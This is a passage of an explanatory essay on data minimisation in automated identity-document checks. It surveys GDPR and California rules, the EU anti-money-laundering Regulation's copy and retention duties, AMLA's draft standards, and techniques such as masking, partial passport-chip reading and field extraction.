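# Data minimisation in AI checks of identity documents: collecting only the facts that are needed

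## What a document check collects and what the law means by necessary

Data minimisation is the rule that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose. It is part of data protection law in Europe and well beyond, and it applies to hospital records and shop mailing lists as well as identity documents. The rule is harder to follow in identity document checks than in most activities, because a passport or driving licence carries many facts about its holder and the person asking to see it usually needs only one or two.

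Software now does much of this checking. *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* (2026) describes how banks, finance apps and telecom companies routinely have customers upload photographs of their documents, often with a live selfie. A document check is an automated process that reads an identity document, tests whether it is genuine and may match it to a face. The relying party is the business or public body that needs the result, and the vendor is the company that supplies or runs the check.

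### The steps of a check

The *API Manual* from IDScan.net, a vendor in New Orleans, is for programmers whose software sends documents to the company's servers. It lists the fields sent and returned, so it is a good guide to the data that each step creates.

A check begins when the customer holds the document up to a phone camera or a clerk slides it into a desktop scanner, producing a document image, usually of both sides. The choice of device affects what the later tests can find. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a flatbed scanner preserves microprinting and fine security patterns, a phone camera picks up the interference lines of a photographed screen, and video adds motion and depth. The system can also record the circumstances of the upload. IDScan.net's list of these details includes the IP address, an estimated latitude and longitude,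 the time zone and a description of the browser.

Next the software classifies the document. IDEMIA's *Document authentication methods*, a vendor's account of its own product, says this step establishes the document's type, issuing authority, version and class. Later tests depend on this classification. In *Zero-to-One IDV* (2025), a conceptual model of such checks, the software compares the document's layout and features with a database of templates, so it has to know which template applies. IDScan.net's document types include green cards, military identity cards and the Common Access Card that US defence staff carry, so the type alone may disclose somebody's immigration status or employer.

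The software then reads the document to produce the extracted fields. Optical character recognition turns the printed text into data, and a separate routine decodes the barcode or, on a passport, the machine-readable zone (the lines of capitals and chevrons at the foot of the photo page). Some documents also hold a chip. On some documents, the software must derive the chip's access key from the printed zone or barcode, according to the *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards that certifies vendors of document checks. Even a check that relies on the chip may therefore have to read part of the printed surface first. IDScan.net's response has places for 31 extracted fields, including date of birth, home address, eye colour, weight, race and Social Security number, but no field for "over 18".

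To catch both forged documents and genuine ones that have been altered, the software checks whether the parts of a document match. IDScan.net's *Authentication* page describes comparing the text on the front with the barcode on the back, and the barcode with the chip. The same product photographs the front and back in white, infrared and ultraviolet light, making six images, because security printers use inks that look different under each. AAMVA (2025), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, defines several of these inks in its licence standard, including a fluorescent ink that glows under ultraviolet and a "drop-out" ink that vanishes in infrared. An ordinary phone camera does not record these effects, so the six-image test needs a dedicated scanner. The vendor may also send the data to a state licensing agency, an address-checking service or a US sanctions watchlist.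 Each test adds a score or a flag to the record.

These tests use far more of the document than the answer requires. The FIDO Alliance notes that editing a date of birth on a captured image may leave a box around the characters and a break in the background print. Software that received only the eight digits of the date could not check for these signs.

A person can present a genuine card that belongs to somebody else. The FIDO Alliance treats this as a separate problem with its own certification, and vendors sell the check for it as an optional step. In IDScan.net's *Authentication Use Cases*, the customer's software adds a selfie as a seventh image when it switches on face matching. The vendor's system crops the portrait from the document image and compares it with the selfie. Face recognition software generally does this by computing a biometric template, a numerical description of a face,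 for each picture and measuring the distance between the two templates. The system returns a confidence score and an estimated rate of false acceptance. The response also has fields for both cropped faces and for an image of the signature.

A liveness check usually accompanies the face match. It uses the selfie or a short video to test whether the camera is seeing a real person rather than a printed photograph or a recording. It produces another score and sometimes a video.

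The system then combines the scores and accepts the document, rejects it or passes it to a human reviewer. It will sometimes be wrong. Das and colleagues tested publicly available models on synthetic identity cards of a kind that was not in the models' training data. At security-oriented settings, even the strongest model accepted more than a quarter of the fakes. Such high error rates give vendors and relying parties a motive to keep the evidence.

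The last step is storage, and how much the vendor or the relying party stores depends on settings and contracts. One option in the *API Manual* returns the document image to the relying party along with the result, so copies can end up in two places. The reporter Brian Krebs found a full record of his own driving licence for sale on a criminal site. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the record held six image files, which showed the front and back in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light and had the date and time in their names.

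### A customer who must be over 18

A shop that must know whether a customer is over 18 needs only a yes or a no. Even a date of birth tells the shop more than it needs, since it picks out one day among roughly 29,000 in an eighty-year span.

The front of a typical North American driving licence shows a portrait, a signature, the holder's name, address, date of birth, sex, height and eye colour, the licence number, the classes of vehicle the holder may drive, and the dates of issue and expiry. The barcode on the back repeats most of this. AAMVA's standard has 22 mandatory barcode elements, and states must leave all of them unencrypted. Age verification is one of the card's stated functions, but a scanner cannot read the age alone. It decodes the whole barcode, so the software holds every field before it can discard any. States cannot reduce the barcode to an age on cards that comply with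 the federal REAL ID rule, because *Machine readable technology on the driver's license or identification card* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to encode at least the name, date of birth, gender, address and licence number.

Nebraska encodes much more than the minimum. The Nebraska DMV's *Barcode Reader Calibration Sheet* (March 2026) lists 38 fields, including weight, hair colour, organ-donor status and veteran status. One field is race or ethnicity, with a note that it "does not print on card". AAMVA removed race and ethnicity from its standard in the 2025 revision, along with other barcode items that the holder could not read on the card. The Nebraska sheet cites the 2025 standard in its heading but still includes the field. Mindy Stephens, who manages AAMVA's programme for physical credentials, said in remarks published by Keesing Technologies that people who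 do not know what the barcode contains "may be unknowingly sharing personal data".

The same barcode has a field called "Under 21 Until", which contains the date of the holder's twenty-first birthday. Subtracting 21 years gives the date of birth, so the field reveals just as much, although its name suggests less.

So a full scan at the counter would collect 38 barcode fields and six images to answer one yes-or-no question. Face matching would add a seventh image and the match scores. Some relying parties want the larger record. On the App Store, IDScan.net advertises its ID-scanning app, *VeriScan*, as going "beyond simple age verification" and creating "a complete digital record of every visitor". In Europe, whether a shop may create such a record depends on what it needs the record for.

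### Adequate, relevant, limited to what is necessary

The European rule is in Article 5(1)(c) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It says personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation ...". These are three separate tests, and an item of data can pass one and fail another.

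Relevance asks whether an item bears on the question at all. Adequacy asks whether the data, taken together, are enough to answer it reliably. Necessity asks whether the relying party could do without the item. The Irish regulator explains this last test in the Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*: an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. The word "reasonably" carries weight there, because some other means nearly always exists at some price. For a sale over the counter the tests come out roughly like this:

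| Data | Relevant to "over 18"? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Yes | To work out the answer, not afterwards |
| Portrait | Yes, it ties the card to the customer | To look at, not to record |
| Expiry date, security features | Yes, they bear on whether the card is valid and genuine | While the test runs |
| Licence number | Only if the shop looks the card up in a register | Not for an ordinary sale |
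| Address, weight, organ-donor status | No | No |

The portrait on an identity card is relevant because it helps show whether the card belongs to the customer. But a clerk can compare the face with the card in two seconds and record nothing, so a stored copy of the portrait is relevant data that the shop does not need. The comparison is harder online, where the customer is not physically present, so there is some justification for asking for a selfie.

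Collecting too little data can also break the rule. If a website needs to keep children out, asking visitors to type in a date of birth is inadequate, because a fifteen-year-old can type any year. Software that reads the date from a licence is also inadequate if it doesn't test whether somebody has altered the licence. Minimisation is therefore a poor argument for the weakest possible check. It applies once the relying party has decided how sure it needs to be, and disagreements about document images are often about how much certainty is needed.

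The principle is older than the GDPR. In 1980 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, included a "collection limitation principle" in its privacy guidelines and required data to be relevant to their purpose. The EU's 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR replaced, required data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive". The GDPR's wording appears stricter, because a shop might persuade a regulator that a photograph of a licence is not excessive and still fail to show that it needs one. The United Kingdom has since reworded parts of its version of Article 5, but the minimisation clause in *Chapter II Principles* is the same. The EU is also revising its text. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on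 Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data.

### Purposes, defaults and faces

The minimisation test depends on the purpose of the check, which the relying party states itself. A shop that gives its purpose as "to verify age" needs very little data, but one that writes "to manage visitors and prevent fraud" can claim to need most of the licence. Article 5(1)(b), the purpose limitation rule, constrains this by requiring organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A shop that scans licences for age and later uses the addresses to post advertisements has a problem under this rule, even if every original scan was justified.

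Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), applies the necessity test to time. An organisation may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. In the shop, that purpose ends with the sale. But the shop may have reason to keep some record, because Article 5(2) makes the organisation responsible for demonstrating that it complied, and a licensing inspector may want proof that the shop checked. Much of the dispute over document images is about how much proof is enough and whether a log entry can replace a copy of the card.

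Article 25 of the GDPR already applies when an organisation chooses and configures a system. It requires data protection by design, which means adopting technical and organisational measures that put principles such as minimisation into effect. It also requires data protection by default, which covers how much data is collected, how extensively it is processed, how long it is stored and who can access it. The *API Manual* describes separate settings for reading the front of the card, processing the back and matching the face, so a relying party that only needs an age can leave the face match off. If it leaves the step on because the sample code had it on, it will have trouble justifying that choice under Article 25.

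Article 9 of the GDPR sets a stricter rule for biometric data. It prohibits processing them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Article 4 defines biometric data as the result of "specific technical processing". Software therefore creates biometric data when it turns a licence portrait into a biometric template, but a clerk who compares faces by eye does not. Article 9 also covers racial and ethnic origin, so a car-hire desk in Lisbon that scanned the barcode on a visitor's Nebraska licence would collect data on racial or ethnic origin that neither the visitor nor the clerk could see on the card.

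The duties fall mainly on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. In the simple case, the shop is the controller and the vendor is its processor. If the vendor decides to use the document images for its own purpose, such as training its forgery detector, it becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own justification, because the shop's need to know a customer's age does not justify the vendor's separate use.

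### California's version

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, discusses California's rule alongside the European one. Under section 1798.100(c) of the state's Civil Code, a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes for which it collected or processed the information. California's rule lists use, retention and sharing together with collection, while the GDPR covers these later stages under several principles.

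"Reasonably necessary" sounds laxer than "limited to what is necessary", although the Irish regulator also reads reasonableness into the European test. "Proportionate" tightens the test by requiring the burden on the person to be weighed against the benefit to the business. If a shop's only scanner captures the whole licence, scanning it to sell a bottle of wine might be reasonably necessary but still disproportionate. The section also allows a business to use the data for another purpose that it has disclosed, provided that purpose is compatible with the context of collection. This makes the privacy notice more important, though few people read it at a till. The statute applies only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data volume, so a corner shop in Fresno may fall outside it, while the GDPR covers one in Lyon regardless of its size.

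### Where the limits can go

A relying party can limit data at three points: collection, retention and reuse. At collection, it decides which data to take in. Retention means keeping data after the check has produced its decision. Reuse means any later processing for another purpose, including training models.

Limits on collection, retention and reuse do not protect people equally. Staab and colleagues describe minimisation as choosing where to reduce the data on its path from person to model, and each choice implies a judgement about whom to trust. If the customer's phone sends only "over 18", the customer need not trust the shop or the vendor, or worry about someone breaking into the vendor's servers, because none of them ever has the licence. A promise to delete the image within an hour protects the customer less, since it depends on both the shop and the vendor keeping it. A limit on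 reuse depends on their good conduct for as long as the data exist. But limits on collection are the hardest to reconcile with tests that examine the whole card for signs of forgery, and they leave no image to provide if a bank's auditor or a court later asks for one.

There are four views about where to set the limits. Some people think the relying party should keep a full copy of the document, because only a copy lets someone re-examine the evidence when fraud or a dispute comes to light. Others would let the software read the whole document, extract the few fields the relying party needs, and then delete the image. A third group wants the customer's own device to send a signed proof of the single fact, so that the document is never handed over. A fourth group thinks that for many of these questions the relying party should not ask for an identity document at all.

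## The case for keeping a full copy of the document

Banks have the best-supported case for keeping document images. Anti-money-laundering law requires them to carry out customer due diligence, which means identifying each customer, verifying the identity against a reliable source and monitoring the account for as long as it stays open. A wine shop can discard a customer's details after the sale, but a bank may have to explain years later why it opened an account, quite possibly to a supervisor who thinks it should have refused.

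The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) requires the businesses it covers to keep copies of identity documents, and it will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. These businesses include banks, insurers, crypto-asset firms, lawyers, notaries and estate agents, with professional football clubs added in 2029.

### What a stored copy is for

Compliance officers want a full copy of the document as evidence that somebody checked it. A clerk can type "passport seen, 14 March" into a database without having seen a passport. With the image on file, a supervisor can compare the name, number and expiry date with the account. Article 20(4) of the Regulation requires covered businesses to be able to demonstrate "at all times" that their measures suited the risk. Article 21(3) requires them to record the steps they took and the decisions they made, with supporting documents,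 even when they turned the customer away.

A stored image shows that the bank received a document, but not what the bank tested. The software's scores and logs record the tests, and a bank that keeps the image but discards those records cannot demonstrate that it looked for forgery.

Fraud teams want to keep a full copy because checks fail, as the error rates that Das and colleagues measured suggest. If a bank learns that a batch of forged licences has the wrong typeface in the expiry date, it can search its stored images for other accounts opened with licences from that batch. It could not identify those accounts from extracted fields alone, because an invented name and date of birth look like real ones.

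A copy can also help the customer. If a thief used a doctored passport to open an account in somebody's name, the portrait on that passport may be the victim's best evidence. Under Article 76(5), a covered business may use AI systems to decide whether to accept a customer only if a human meaningfully intervenes in the decision, and the customer may ask for an explanation and challenge the result. The person who reviews a refusal needs to see more than a score, but that justifies keeping the image only until the challenge is over, which usually takes weeks. A later examiner is also limited to what the camera captured and cannot, for example, tilt a photograph to see whether a hologram moves.

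Copies also help to link frauds. The same portrait may appear under five names, or the same kitchen table in the background of images of five licences. A list of extracted fields would reveal a repeated document number, but not a repeated face or background. But an automated search for repeated faces requires biometric templates, and Article 76 allows covered businesses to process such sensitive data only where "strictly necessary" to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. They must also tell customers about this processing and keep the data under a high level of security.

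Finally, a full copy can help investigators. If somebody opened an account under a false name, the text fields contain only the false details, but the portrait may show who it was. Article 78 requires covered businesses to have systems that let them answer official enquiries "fully and speedily", but those enquiries concern whether the business had a relationship with a particular person in the past five years and what kind. A list of names, dates and account types would be enough to answer them. The duty to keep the document itself comes from Article 77.

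Article 76(4) prohibits a bank from processing the copies for commercial purposes or for any further use that is incompatible with preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. Fraud often produces the money that criminals launder, so much anti-fraud work fits within that purpose. Sending customers advertisements does not, and a vendor would struggle to use that purpose to justify training its own models on the images.

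### What a bank has to obtain

Article 22 treats identification and verification separately. To identify a person in an ordinary case, a covered business must obtain "at least":

- all names and surnames
- the place and full date of birth
- nationalities, or refugee or stateless status
- the usual place of residence
- a national identification number and a tax number, where the person has them

Under Article 22(6), the business can verify the customer's identity in two ways. The customer can submit an identity document, which the business supplements with other reliable sources where relevant. Or the customer can use electronic identification, such as an app or login through which a recognised provider confirms their identity. The provider must meet the "substantial" or "high" level of assurance under eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification.

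A bank therefore needs far more information than a wine shop, which only needs to know whether a customer is old enough, and nobody in this debate proposes that banks open accounts on proof of age alone. They disagree about whether a bank must keep a picture of the document as well as the facts taken from it.

The two lists of facts also differ. A passport does not show the holder's usual place of residence, so a bank has to ask for it anyway, as the European Banking Federation's *EBF feedback on AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026) points out. The federation, which represents Europe's banks in Brussels, reads Article 22 as allowing the bank to accept some facts on the customer's word and use the document only to confirm the core of the identity.

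### Copies, references and deletion under Article 77

Article 77(1) requires a covered business to retain "a copy of the documents and information obtained" in customer due diligence. This includes information from electronic identification, so a bank that never sees a passport must still keep what it received from the electronic check.

From July 2027, businesses such as banks must also ensure that the due-diligence records they keep under the article "are not redacted". They therefore cannot use software to blur the portrait or black out the card number and leave the rest legible, which is one of the easiest ways to minimise data in a document image.

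Article 77(2) allows a business to keep a reference to the information instead of a copy, provided that it can produce the information for the authorities immediately and nobody can alter it. The business's internal procedures must list the categories of information it treats this way and explain how staff retrieve them.

Keeping a reference instead of a copy works best for information that somebody else reliably preserves. For example, a bank could keep a reference to a dated extract in a company register if it can retrieve that exact version on demand. A live entry in a population register is less suitable because it changes when the person moves house. For a photographed passport, a reference achieves little. If the vendor stores the image and the bank stores a link to it, the bank has one file fewer but the image still exists. If both delete the image, the link no longer works and the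 bank has broken the rule. The rule's wording is also slightly awkward, since paragraph 1 covers "documents and information" while paragraph 2 allows references to replace copies of "the information". A later sentence contrasts a reference with "a copy or original", which suggests that the drafters had documents in mind too.

Under Article 77(3) the retention period is five years. For an account, it starts when the relationship ends, so if somebody opens an account at 20 and closes it at 60, the bank does not have to delete the copy until they are 65. For a one-off transaction, the period starts on the date of the transaction. For an applicant whom the bank rejects, it starts on the date of the refusal, so the bank can hold a passport image for five years even if the person never became a customer.

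The file may also grow. Article 26 requires businesses to update customer information at least every five years, and every year for higher-risk customers. An update does not have to involve a new document, but if the bank collects one, it adds a copy to the file.

When the five years are up, the business "shall delete" the personal data, unless another EU or national law that complies with the GDPR sets its own period. A competent authority can require further retention case by case where an investigation or prosecution needs it, for at most five more years. Transitional rules cover legal proceedings already pending on 10 July 2027. So even the law most favourable to full copies does not support keeping them indefinitely, and a bank that does so because storage is cheap breaches the same article that requires it to copy passports.

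### The draft standards on documents

The Regulation leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which the European Commission adopts as binding law. The European Banking Authority (EBA) consulted on a first version in March 2025 and delivered a revised one that October. Drafting then passed to AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. On 9 February 2026, AMLA published its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) for consultation.

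Article 6 of the February draft defines what counts as equivalent to a passport or identity card. A state or public authority must have issued the document. It must show all the holder's names, date of birth, facial image and signature, an expiry date and a document number, and it must have security features. A shorter list applies to people, such as refugees, with a legitimate reason for lacking such a document. In every case the business must take reasonable steps to ensure that documents are "authentic and have not been forged or tampered with". This requirement does not mention AI, but a bank that enrols customers through an app will usually meet it with software that examines the whole document.

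Article 7 covers customers who are not physically present. The business must use electronic identification unless it is unavailable or the business cannot reasonably expect the customer to provide it, in which case the business may scan a document remotely. If it scans a document, it must check that the person presenting it is the person in the picture. It must also capture images, video and sound well enough to make the person "unambiguously recognisable", and keep time-stamped copies. The stored records must be readable and "allow for ex-post verifications".

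That last requirement puts the re-examination argument into law. It also covers more than a picture of the passport, because the stored records can include video and sound from the session. But Article 7 directs customers first to a method that needs no document image, and a business that scans documents must be able to justify to its supervisor why it did not use the alternatives. The law firm HSF Kramer reads this as a clear sign that AMLA wants to prioritise electronic identification, though it adds that it is unclear exactly when such a method counts as unavailable.

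The consultation drew 325 responses. AMLA refined the draft, discussed it with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and published its final report under the same title on 30 September 2026. The wording on copies may therefore differ from the February draft's. AMLA announced on 1 October that it had submitted the final draft to the Commission, which still has to adopt and publish it before it becomes binding. AMLA proposes that the standards apply six months after they enter into force, so they would have to enter into force by about 10 January 2027 to apply from the same date as the Regulation.

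### What the banks asked AMLA to change

In its response of 7 May 2026, the European Banking Federation mostly asked for banks to collect and verify less. It wanted verification to cover only the full name, date of birth and country of residence, and thought banks should record a customer's extra nationalities only where there was a clear reason. It also argued for the principle "once identified, always identified", under which a bank would not need a new document just because the old passport had expired. That would reduce the number of document images in a long-standing customer's file, although the federation's stated concern was cost and proportionality.

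The banks hardly disagreed with AMLA about the copies themselves. Their federation's proposed wording for the clause on stored records deleted the requirement that the verified information be "up-to-date", but kept the time-stamped copies, the images, the videos and the later verification. But the federation also asked for a general rule that businesses apply all the safeguards in proportion to the risk, which might allow a less complete record for a low-risk customer.

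The federation also resisted the preference for electronic identification. It wanted AMLA to delete the duty to justify a remote scan, because Article 22 of the Regulation ranks neither method above the other. It also asked that banks be allowed, rather than required, to accept electronic identification at the counter. It has a practical point, since many customers do not yet have a suitable electronic identity. But these changes would let banks go on scanning passports when they had another way to verify the customer.

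In contrast to this restraint, the federation asked AMLA to confirm that banks may begin collecting the additional data before July 2027, on the basis of a "legitimate interest" under the GDPR. Until the new duty applies, this argument justifies collecting data on the grounds that the law will require it later, which falls short of necessity in the ordinary sense.

### What the data protection authorities objected to

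On 8 July 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, commented on the EBA's first draft. Its general objection was that only information "strictly necessary" to comply with the Regulation may be processed, so it asked the EBA to assess each type of mandatory data separately (EDPB, 2025).

The EDPB also wanted the words "at least" deleted from seven articles. A list that begins "at least" sets a minimum but no maximum, so a cautious bank can add to it and a customer cannot tell how much the law requires. The EDPB relied on a 2022 judgment about public registers of company owners, in which the EU's Court of Justice found that the same words did not sufficiently define which data the public could see. A register open to everyone is more intrusive than a bank's file, so the comparison is imperfect, but the concern about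 open-ended lists still applies. It also applies to the Regulation itself, since Article 22 begins its list with "at least", and a technical standard cannot change that.

The most important objection to keeping document images concerns security. Because a breach can lead to identity fraud, the EDPB wanted the standards to remind businesses to store copies securely and restrict access to them. It added that, whenever possible, businesses should extract and store only the essential data, "rather than retaining a full photocopy of the entire document". Fraud is therefore also a reason not to keep full copies, since a clear image of a real passport could help somebody impersonate its owner.

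AMLA's February 2026 draft met several of the EDPB's objections, but not this one:

| What the EDPB asked for in July 2025 | The draft of February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Delete "at least" | Gone from the articles on names and identity documents, but present in those on place of birth and company ownership |
| Be flexible about the city of birth | The country is enough, but the bank must collect more if the document shows it |
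| Clarify how far a bank must look for other nationalities | The bank must obtain all of them, but verifying one is enough if the customer declares them in good faith |
| Make clear that banks need not read biometric data in documents | Biometric data no longer among the conditions for a valid document |
| Remove "explicit consent", since the customer has no free choice | Gone |
| Clarify whether alternatives such as driving licences count | No place of birth or nationality among the conditions, so many licences appear to qualify |
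| Recommend extracting essential data instead of keeping a photocopy | No such recital, and Article 7 requires copies from remote checks |

The EDPB was not responsible for every change. The EBA received 170 written responses to its consultation and had already revised the draft before AMLA took over. A comparison of the texts in EY's *Regulatorische Standards im Fokus* shows that the place-of-birth rule, for instance, changed in the EBA's October 2025 version.

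That rule also lets a bank open an account knowing only the customer's country of birth, so the city can hardly be necessary. Yet the bank must collect the city if the passport shows it. The amount of data the bank takes therefore depends on what the document contains rather than on the purpose of the check.

### Whether a bank can keep everything and still collect little

Article 77 and the EDPB's advice are arguably compatible, although one requires unredacted copies and the other recommends extracting a few fields. The ban on redaction applies to what the bank has obtained. How much it must obtain depends on Article 22, which refers to the information, documents and data "necessary for the verification" of identity, and on the GDPR's minimisation rule. On this reading, a bank that obtains little information can keep a complete, unredacted record that is still small.

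The argument works well for electronic identification, where the bank receives a set of facts and a confirmation that they are genuine, keeps all of it for the required period, and has no passport image to redact. It also works for the extra data that a document check can produce. Article 22 does not require infrared images or the location of the customer's phone, but if the software collects them as part of due diligence, the bank has arguably obtained them and must keep them. A bank that wants to minimise data therefore has to limit what the software collects, in the settings, before the check runs, because it may not be free to delete any of it afterwards.

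The argument against keeping a full copy is much weaker when a customer photographs a passport at home. Article 22(6) describes the customer submitting a document, and the February draft requires the bank to obtain the document and keep copies that somebody can verify later. A vendor might say that the bank has obtained only four fields, because the software reads them in memory and never saves the image, but this is hard to reconcile with Article 22(6) and even harder to reconcile with the draft. Those who favour full copies therefore have the better reading of the law on remote scans for due diligence, at least if the final standards keep the draft's wording.

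No court has applied Article 77, because it is not yet in effect, and the EDPB did not discuss it when it recommended extraction. The EDPB's phrase "whenever possible" allows for a legal duty to keep the whole document. The consultant František Nonnemann writes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that the Regulation supplements the GDPR and does not create a separate data protection regime. This supports the view that minimisation still governs collection, but it does not settle what to do with a scanned passport. The next official opportunity for an answer comes when the Commission adopts the standards and can formally consult the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EDPB.

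Whatever the answer, it will apply only to customer due diligence. A wine shop, hotel or social media company cannot cite Article 77 to justify keeping copies of licences unless the Regulation covers it for some other reason. Even a bank needs a different justification to copy a document for purposes unrelated to preventing money laundering. The Polish data protection authority has fined ING Bank Śląski for scanning documents when anti-money-laundering law did not require it.

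## The case for reading the needed fields and deleting the image

Where anti-money-laundering law does not require a copy, many people who accept that a business needs to see the document think the business should delete the scan after the check and keep only the result and the few required fields. The EDPB's advice to extract essential data instead of keeping a photocopy rests on the same idea.

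The Dutch government gives the public similar advice. According to RvIG (2025), the national office for identity data, an organisation may copy an identity document only where the law allows it, as it does for employers, banks and notaries. Elsewhere, a look at the document is often enough. RvIG warns that a fraudster can use a copy to apply for a loan or a phone contract, leaving the holder with the bills. Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues that breaches strengthen the case for systems that limit how much identity data third parties receive or store. (KYC stands for "know your customer".)

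Several techniques put this view into practice. They differ mainly in how far the image is sent before it is deleted, and so in how many organisations the customer has to trust.

### Checking the document on the device

With on-device processing, software on the customer's phone or the relying party's scanner reads and judges the document, so the image doesn't have to go anywhere else. It runs the usual steps with models stored on the device, sends out a result, perhaps with one or two fields, and clears the image from memory. Jadhav (2026), in *OCR Studio sets out four principles for zero-trust KYC*, reports that the vendor OCR Studio is calling for local processing and fewer transfers of identity data. OCR Studio has a commercial interest in the idea.

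Checking the document on the customer's phone protects the customer against a break-in at the vendor and against the vendor reusing the image, because the vendor never has it. But the customer controls the phone. A seventeen-year-old with some technical skill could alter the app to always send "over 18", or replace the camera picture with a prepared image. A forger can also install the app and try one fake after another until the local models accept one, without the vendor noticing the failures. These attacks are much harder at a shop counter, because the scanner belongs to the shop.

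An "on-device" app processes the image on the phone but can still upload it, so a relying party that wants to minimise data has to check what the app sends.

### Masking before upload

Masking hides details before the customer sends a copy, so the customer does not have to trust the recipient to ignore or delete them. RvIG offers a free app for this, KopieID. The customer photographs the document and chooses what to hide from a list of its details, and the app finds those details on the image and covers them with bars. The customer can also add a watermark stating who the copy is for and why. According to Government.nl's *Make a secure copy of your ID with the KopieID app*, the details to hide may include the photo, the signature and the BSN, the Dutch citizen service number, depending on who wants the copy and for what.

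A watermark leaves all the data on the copy visible, but it makes the copy harder to reuse, because a lender that receives a passport copy marked "car hire, 3 March" has good reason to refuse it.

Masking often fails because the same detail appears twice. Government.nl's *How do I prevent a copy of my ID being used* tells people to make the BSN unreadable in the number line at the bottom of the document as well. Masking software can also cover the wrong part of the document. On the App Store listing for RvIG's *KopieID*, one user complained that the bars for the BSN and document number were on the wrong line, leaving both numbers visible. The developer apologised and offered to investigate. A single complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to check the copy before sending it.

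Sometimes the recipient needs the hidden detail. Reconi, a Dutch company that accepts masked copies, requires sole traders to leave the BSN visible because it has to link the number to their account with eHerkenning, a login for businesses. Masking also interferes with forgery tests, which rely on the background print and on comparing parts of the document. Masking therefore suits recipients that want a record of the document more than those that have to test whether it is genuine. From July 2027, EU banks will not be allowed to redact their due-diligence records.

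The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) lets holders of Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number, download a masked version of the card. UIDAI's *What is Masked Aadhaar?* defines masking as replacing the first eight digits with "xxxx-xxxx", which leaves only the last four visible. The Indian tax-filing company ClearTax points out that the file still contains the photograph, personal details and a QR code, so the masking protects only the number. The file also carries UIDAI's digital signature, which a recipient can check. *How to download masked Aadhaar?*, a help article from the stockbroker Zerodha, also suggests covering the eight digits with a pen, but a copy masked that way has no such signature. NDTV reports that a masked Aadhaar is legally valid as proof of identity but not for electronic customer checks or Aadhaar authentication.

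Official advice about Aadhaar copies has been inconsistent. The Quint's *FAQ* reports that UIDAI advised people in May 2022 not to share photocopies of their cards, then withdrew the advice within 48 hours. UIDAI also offers a way to hide the Aadhaar number, which is odd given its assurance that nobody can harm people just by knowing it. A better argument for masking is that when the same number appears in many databases, anyone who obtains two of them can join the records.

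### Reading part of a passport chip

The chip in a modern passport stores its contents in separate files known as data groups. The layout comes from ICAO (2019), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, which also requires a header file and a security file on every chip. Software can therefore read some groups and leave others alone. It works like this:

1. The software opens the connection with a password derived from the machine-readable zone, or with an access number printed on the document, as Innovatrics' *NFC Chip Reading* explains in its documentation for developers.
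2. It reads data group 1, which repeats the machine-readable zone. If it needs to match a face, it also reads data group 2, the portrait.
3. It reads the security file. According to ZKPassport's *Understanding Key Data Structures in eMRTDs*, this contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each data group.
4. It computes the hash of data group 1 and compares it with the one in the security file.
5. It verifies the signature on the security file. Innovatrics' *NFC Reading* describes the chain behind it: a national authority signs the certificate of the body that signs the passports.

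Because each data group has its own hash, the software can verify that data group 1 is genuine without reading the portrait. On a passport, data group 1 is typically 93 bytes long, including the 88 characters of the machine-readable zone. A photograph of the page is many thousands of times larger and contains much more information about the holder. The signature is far harder to forge than anything a camera can examine.

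But data groups are fairly coarse. According to the vendor Regula, data group 1 includes the name, date of birth, nationality and sex, so a shop that wants only the birth date gets the name as well. Jadhav (2026), in *Kinegram lets identity providers limit data read from document chips*, reports that the vendor Kinegram has added settings for retrieving "only the fields required". On a standard passport, such settings let the software skip whole groups, but to get the birth date it still has to read the name too and then discard the name.

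If the software skips the portrait, it can't match a face, so a teenager could use a parent's passport. The security file also includes a hash of the portrait, which stays the same for the life of the passport. Two businesses that keep this file could work out that they share a customer, even if neither has read the picture.

### Extracting fields and redacting images

Many driving licences and older identity cards have no chip, so the software has to work from a picture. In field-level extraction, it identifies the type of document, uses the known layout to find the date of birth, and reads only that strip of text. It can catch most reading errors with a check digit. In the machine-readable zone, each digit of the date is multiplied by 7, 3 or 1 in a repeating pattern, and the last digit of the total is the check digit. For 12 August 1974, written 740812, the products are 49, 12, 0, 56,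 3 and 2, which add up to 122, so the check digit is 2. Misreading any one digit of the date changes the check digit, so the software can catch that mistake without keeping the picture.

A forger can do the same arithmetic, so the software still has to test the whole image for forgery before deleting it. It can then turn the birth date into "over 18", return that answer and discard the date.

Some commercial tools are instead making more images available. Dynamsoft sells a scanner that reads the machine-readable zone and returns the fields as text. In June 2026 the company added the option to retrieve the portrait, a cropped image of the document and the full camera frame from the same scan, according to Data Collection Online's *Dynamsoft MRZ Scanner SDK Now Returns Portrait And Document Images* (2026). Developers choose which of these to retrieve, but a business that only wanted text can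 now get the images too.

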